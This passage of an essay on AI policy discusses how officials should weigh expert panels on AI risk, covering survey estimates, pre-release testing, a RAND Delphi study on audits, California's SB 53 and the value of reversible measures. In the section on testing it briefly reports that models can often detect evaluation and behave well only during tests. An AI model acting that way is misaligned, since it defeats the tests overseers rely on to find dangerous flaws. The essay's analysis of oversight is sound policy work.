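The official first has to sort the experts' claims into facts, forecasts, means and aims. "This model helped a novice break into a network" is a claim about facts, and "models will do so routinely by 2028" is a forecast. Claims about means concern what a measure would achieve, and claims about aims concern what is worth pursuing or who owes what to whom. The sorting is needed because knowing more about AI doesn't give a panel the right to choose a society's aims, as Estlund argued about rule by experts. Many claims combine aims with one of the other kinds, and only the parts that aren't about aims should go through the rest of the test.

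Checking the panel's expertise, selection and evidence gives the official a rough idea of how wrong the panel could be. The official needs that idea to judge whether such an error would change the decision, so that question comes last. If a measure would be worth adopting even with the risk overestimated tenfold, the official doesn't need to find out whether the panel overestimated it twofold.

### The 10% estimates

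Saeri and colleagues' panel of 272 experts gave each of 18 AI risks an average probability of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These estimates are forecasts, although deciding what counts as a catastrophe involves value judgments. The panelists know a lot about AI, but the organisers chose them for their experience and research, not for a record of accurate forecasting.

Many of these panelists volunteered, so a panel selected differently might well give different numbers. Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, so anyone can recompute the averages, but a reader who wants to check the individual estimates will mostly find arguments.

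How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Under the earlier rule, which compares the risk with the cost divided by the loss, a reporting scheme that costs $100 million and cuts the chance of catastrophe by a fiftieth is worth having if that chance is above 0.5%. For a licensing system that costs $40 billion and halves the chance, the threshold is 8%. At 10%, both are worth having. If the true figure were 5%, the reporting scheme would still save far more than it cost, but the licensing system would save less than it cost. An official could therefore adopt the reporting scheme on the panel's word, but should look for much better evidence before adopting the licensing system.

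### Developers' responsibility

The same panel rated developers of general-purpose AI among those most responsible for dealing with the risks. Its ratings mixed factual questions with a question about aims, namely whether developers have a duty to act. On that question, the panelists' votes should count for no more than other people's.

AI specialists are well placed to judge what a developer can do to a model before release. They may know less about what a hospital or bank can do once it has built the model into its own systems. A panel with more staff from leading AI companies, or more hospital managers, might have assigned more responsibility to the businesses that use the models. Researchers can check some of these judgments, for instance by testing whether a developer's safeguard still works after a customer has modified the model.

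A legislature that wants developers to pay for harm doesn't need the panel's view of their duties. Saeri and colleagues point out that the people most exposed to AI risks are often not the ones best placed to reduce them, so developers may take too little care unless they bear the cost. That argument fails for harms developers can't prevent, because liability would then raise prices without making anyone safer. The decision therefore depends on whether the panel is right about which harms developers can prevent.

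### Testing before release

Expert agreement that developers should test their models before release deserves more weight in a policymaker's decision than agreement on a claim that depends on disputed aims. Whether testing is worth the time and money is partly a value judgment, but few people object to finding dangerous flaws before the public does. The remaining question is whether testing would find those flaws, and AI researchers know what tests can find.

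Support also comes from groups selected in different ways. In the 2023 governance survey, 98% of respondents backed tests for dangerous capabilities. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, most experts thought that audits before release would reduce risk, and 98% considered them technically feasible. Some people may have answered both surveys, but the second included far fewer company staff, which makes it harder to explain the agreement as staff endorsing their employers' policies.

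The evidence is also open to inspection. Bommasani and colleagues describe how Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 after it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. They also report that testing has a serious weakness because models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. A model that behaves well only during tests would therefore pass them.

An official can use the experts' agreement to justify a requirement to test and publish the results. If the panels have overestimated what tests can find, that requirement will waste some money and give false comfort. A law that lets a regulator block a release because of a test result depends much more on the test being accurate, so the official would also need to know how often that test misses a danger or raises a false alarm.

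### RAND's finding on audits and mandatory standards

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the results of a Delphi study that RAND ran in January and February 2025. Over three rounds, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures. RAND wanted to find out which measures would give developers an incentive to reduce the likelihood of catastrophes such as a major cyberattack, the misuse of AI for bioweapons or a loss of human control.

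The experts weren't very optimistic about any of the governance measures. They were unsure whether most categories were desirable or feasible, and by the last round they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most. The two they found most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

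Romanosky and colleagues conclude that decision-makers may do best to focus on promising measures that don't need the federal government. They suggest well-designed disclosure programmes and a safe harbour that protects researchers from legal action when they look for flaws in AI systems. They write that progress may depend on the states and on voluntary action by companies and non-profits.

Suppose mandatory audits would cut the risk by 30% but have a 5% chance of becoming law, while a voluntary standard would cut it by 4% and has an 80% chance of adoption. The expected reduction is 1.5% for the audits and 3.2% for the standard. A panel of experts could reasonably call the standard more promising, although the audits would reduce the risk more than seven times as much if a legislature adopted them. A newspaper that summarised the panel's view as "experts doubt that mandatory audits work"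 would be presenting a judgment partly about politics as one about merit.

This also explains how RAND's panel and the one assembled by Uuk and colleagues could both be right. Uuk and colleagues asked their experts whether each measure would be technically feasible if the law required it. Congress could easily fail to require a technically feasible measure. But politics may not fully explain the difference, because RAND's experts were unsure about desirability too. They may have worried about a shortage of competent auditors, a problem that several commenters on the California report raised.

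Under the five-question test, RAND's finding therefore combines a claim about means with a forecast about politics. A panel of AI and policy specialists has relevant knowledge of both, but this one had only 24 members. The ranking's usefulness depends most on who is using it. A campaign group with a small budget can use it to decide where to focus its effort. It is much less useful to a member of Congress, because Congress would be rejecting audits on the basis of a forecast that it was likely to reject them.

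Political forecasts also go out of date quickly. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, during the study, so the panelists may have grown more sceptical about feasibility partly because of the news and partly because of each other's arguments. By the time RAND published the results 14 months later, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which makes voluntary standards look less promising. Three months after publication, the Commerce Department forced the same company to disable two models, a government restriction on a particular actor. Both events are reasons to ask the 24 experts again, although neither disproves the forecast that comprehensive federal measures are unlikely.

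The emphasis on the states has held up better. Seven months after the panel finished, California passed a law on frontier AI.

### What California took from its experts

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to lead a report on how the state should govern AI. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and issued the final version on 17 June. Bommasani was one of the report's two lead writers. The group took no position on any bill.

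Much of the group's advice was about getting better information. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of major developers' openness, in which developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects on society. They favour what they call "trust but verify", in which developers publish what they do and outsiders check it.

The agreement behind this advice is less independent than the number of contributors suggests. The group based its account of AI's abilities and risks directly on the International AI Safety Report, which several of its members had helped to write. Casper and colleagues had criticised the company ties of five researchers, and three of those five also contributed to this advice, with Li as a co-leader, Percy Liang as an adviser and Ion Stoica as a reviewer of the draft. But the case for disclosure doesn't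 depend heavily on trusting the contributors, since anyone can check what companies publish.

Newsom signed the new law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee said that the bill sought to implement the report's recommendations and described its approach as "very light-touch". The law follows some of the advice closely and departs from it elsewhere:

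| Experts' advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Developers should disclose their safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports |
| Developers should report harmful incidents, and users should be able to | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and the public may do so |
| The law should protect whistleblowers | Protects employees who report safety violations |
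| Outsiders should check developers' claims | Developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators but need not hire any |
| Researchers who test models should have a safe harbour | No safe harbour |
| Thresholds should not rest on company size or training computation alone | Covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue |

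An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September 2025. The experts had given reasons for outside checks without saying whether the state should impose them on companies that objected. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes a "tumultuous year of negotiations". The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

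The revenue threshold shows how experts and politicians can divide the work. Bommasani and colleagues warned that company size is a poor guide to risk, because small firms can build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. They also wrote that exempting small businesses may make sense if the aim is to encourage startups. Legislators, whose job is to choose between such aims, had to decide whether helping startups was worth the chance of missing a dangerous model from a small developer.

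The report's effect is harder to judge. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The first bill had also included safety disclosures and whistleblower protections, and the second included whistleblower protections before the final report came out. The experts' agreement may have mattered mainly because it let a governor who had rejected one bill for lack of evidence sign a narrower one a year later.

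### Starting with cheap, reversible steps

Weak expert agreement can justify a measure that costs little and can be withdrawn. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is real, perhaps because the experts are split, and expects to know for certain in a year. If the danger is real, it will do $20 billion of damage in that year unless there is a rule to prevent it. Either of two possible rules would prevent all of the damage.

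The first rule costs $10 billion at the start, which nobody can recover. Waiting a year costs nothing if the danger is imaginary and $30 billion if it is real ($20 billion in damage plus $10 billion for the rule). With a 20% chance that the danger is real, waiting costs $6 billion on average, so it is cheaper than adopting the rule now. The second rule costs $1 billion a year, and the government can repeal it if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Waiting a year to adopt it costs $4 billion on average (20% of $20 billion), so it is better to act now. Adopting the first rule immediately makes sense only if the official thinks the danger is at least 33% likely to be real. For the second rule, the threshold is 5%.

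The example assumes that the evidence will become available whatever the official does. If companies will report what they know only when a rule requires it, an official who waits a year to make that rule will know no more than before. Casper and colleagues' case for process regulation is strongest in this situation.

Incident reporting is a good candidate for an early step. Depending on the area, between 70% and 91% of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues thought that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce risk. A developer has to file a report only when something goes wrong. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow list of harms and revising it as reports come in, which makes early mistakes easier to correct. If AI turned out to be much safer than the experts fear, the reports would help show that.

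Incident reporting still costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost a US agency billions of dollars over ten years. They expect the benefits to be much larger, but the benefits depend on companies actually reporting. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute attributes this partly to uncertainty about which incidents the law covers. A narrow list of reportable incidents keeps the number of reports manageable but makes such gaps more likely.

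A ban on releasing a model, or a long pause in development, needs stronger support than a measure that is easier to reverse. A startup that closes during a pause may not reopen when the pause ends, and patients can't get back the years they spent waiting for a treatment that was delayed. Before imposing either, a government should want agreement among experts with different employers and assumptions, independently checked evidence, and a good estimate of what the measure would achieve.

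But inaction can also be irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall every copy. Bommasani and colleagues give the early internet as another example. Its designers wrote the rules for a small community of users who trusted one another, and the resulting security flaws were very hard to remove once businesses and the public depended on the network. An official who demands strong expert agreement before every irreversible step should also demand it before allowing an irreversible release.

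A serious objection is that ranking measures by the losses they cause and how easily they can be reversed is itself a value judgment. To call the losses from a delay small, for example, someone has to decide how much companies' profits and patients' waiting time should count. People who fear extinction may regard another year of unrestricted development as the least reversible choice of all, while people who expect AI to cure diseases may say the same of a pause. Putting the burden of proof on new rules also favours whoever benefits from the status quo.

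Differences in values do limit what expert agreement can settle, but more for some measures than for others. People with very different values could agree that incident reporting is a small burden compared with a pause, and a legislature can act on that agreement without deciding which of them is right about the future. They won't agree about the pause, so the legislature has to choose whose losses to put first. It should say openly that it is making that choice instead of presenting it as the experts' decision.
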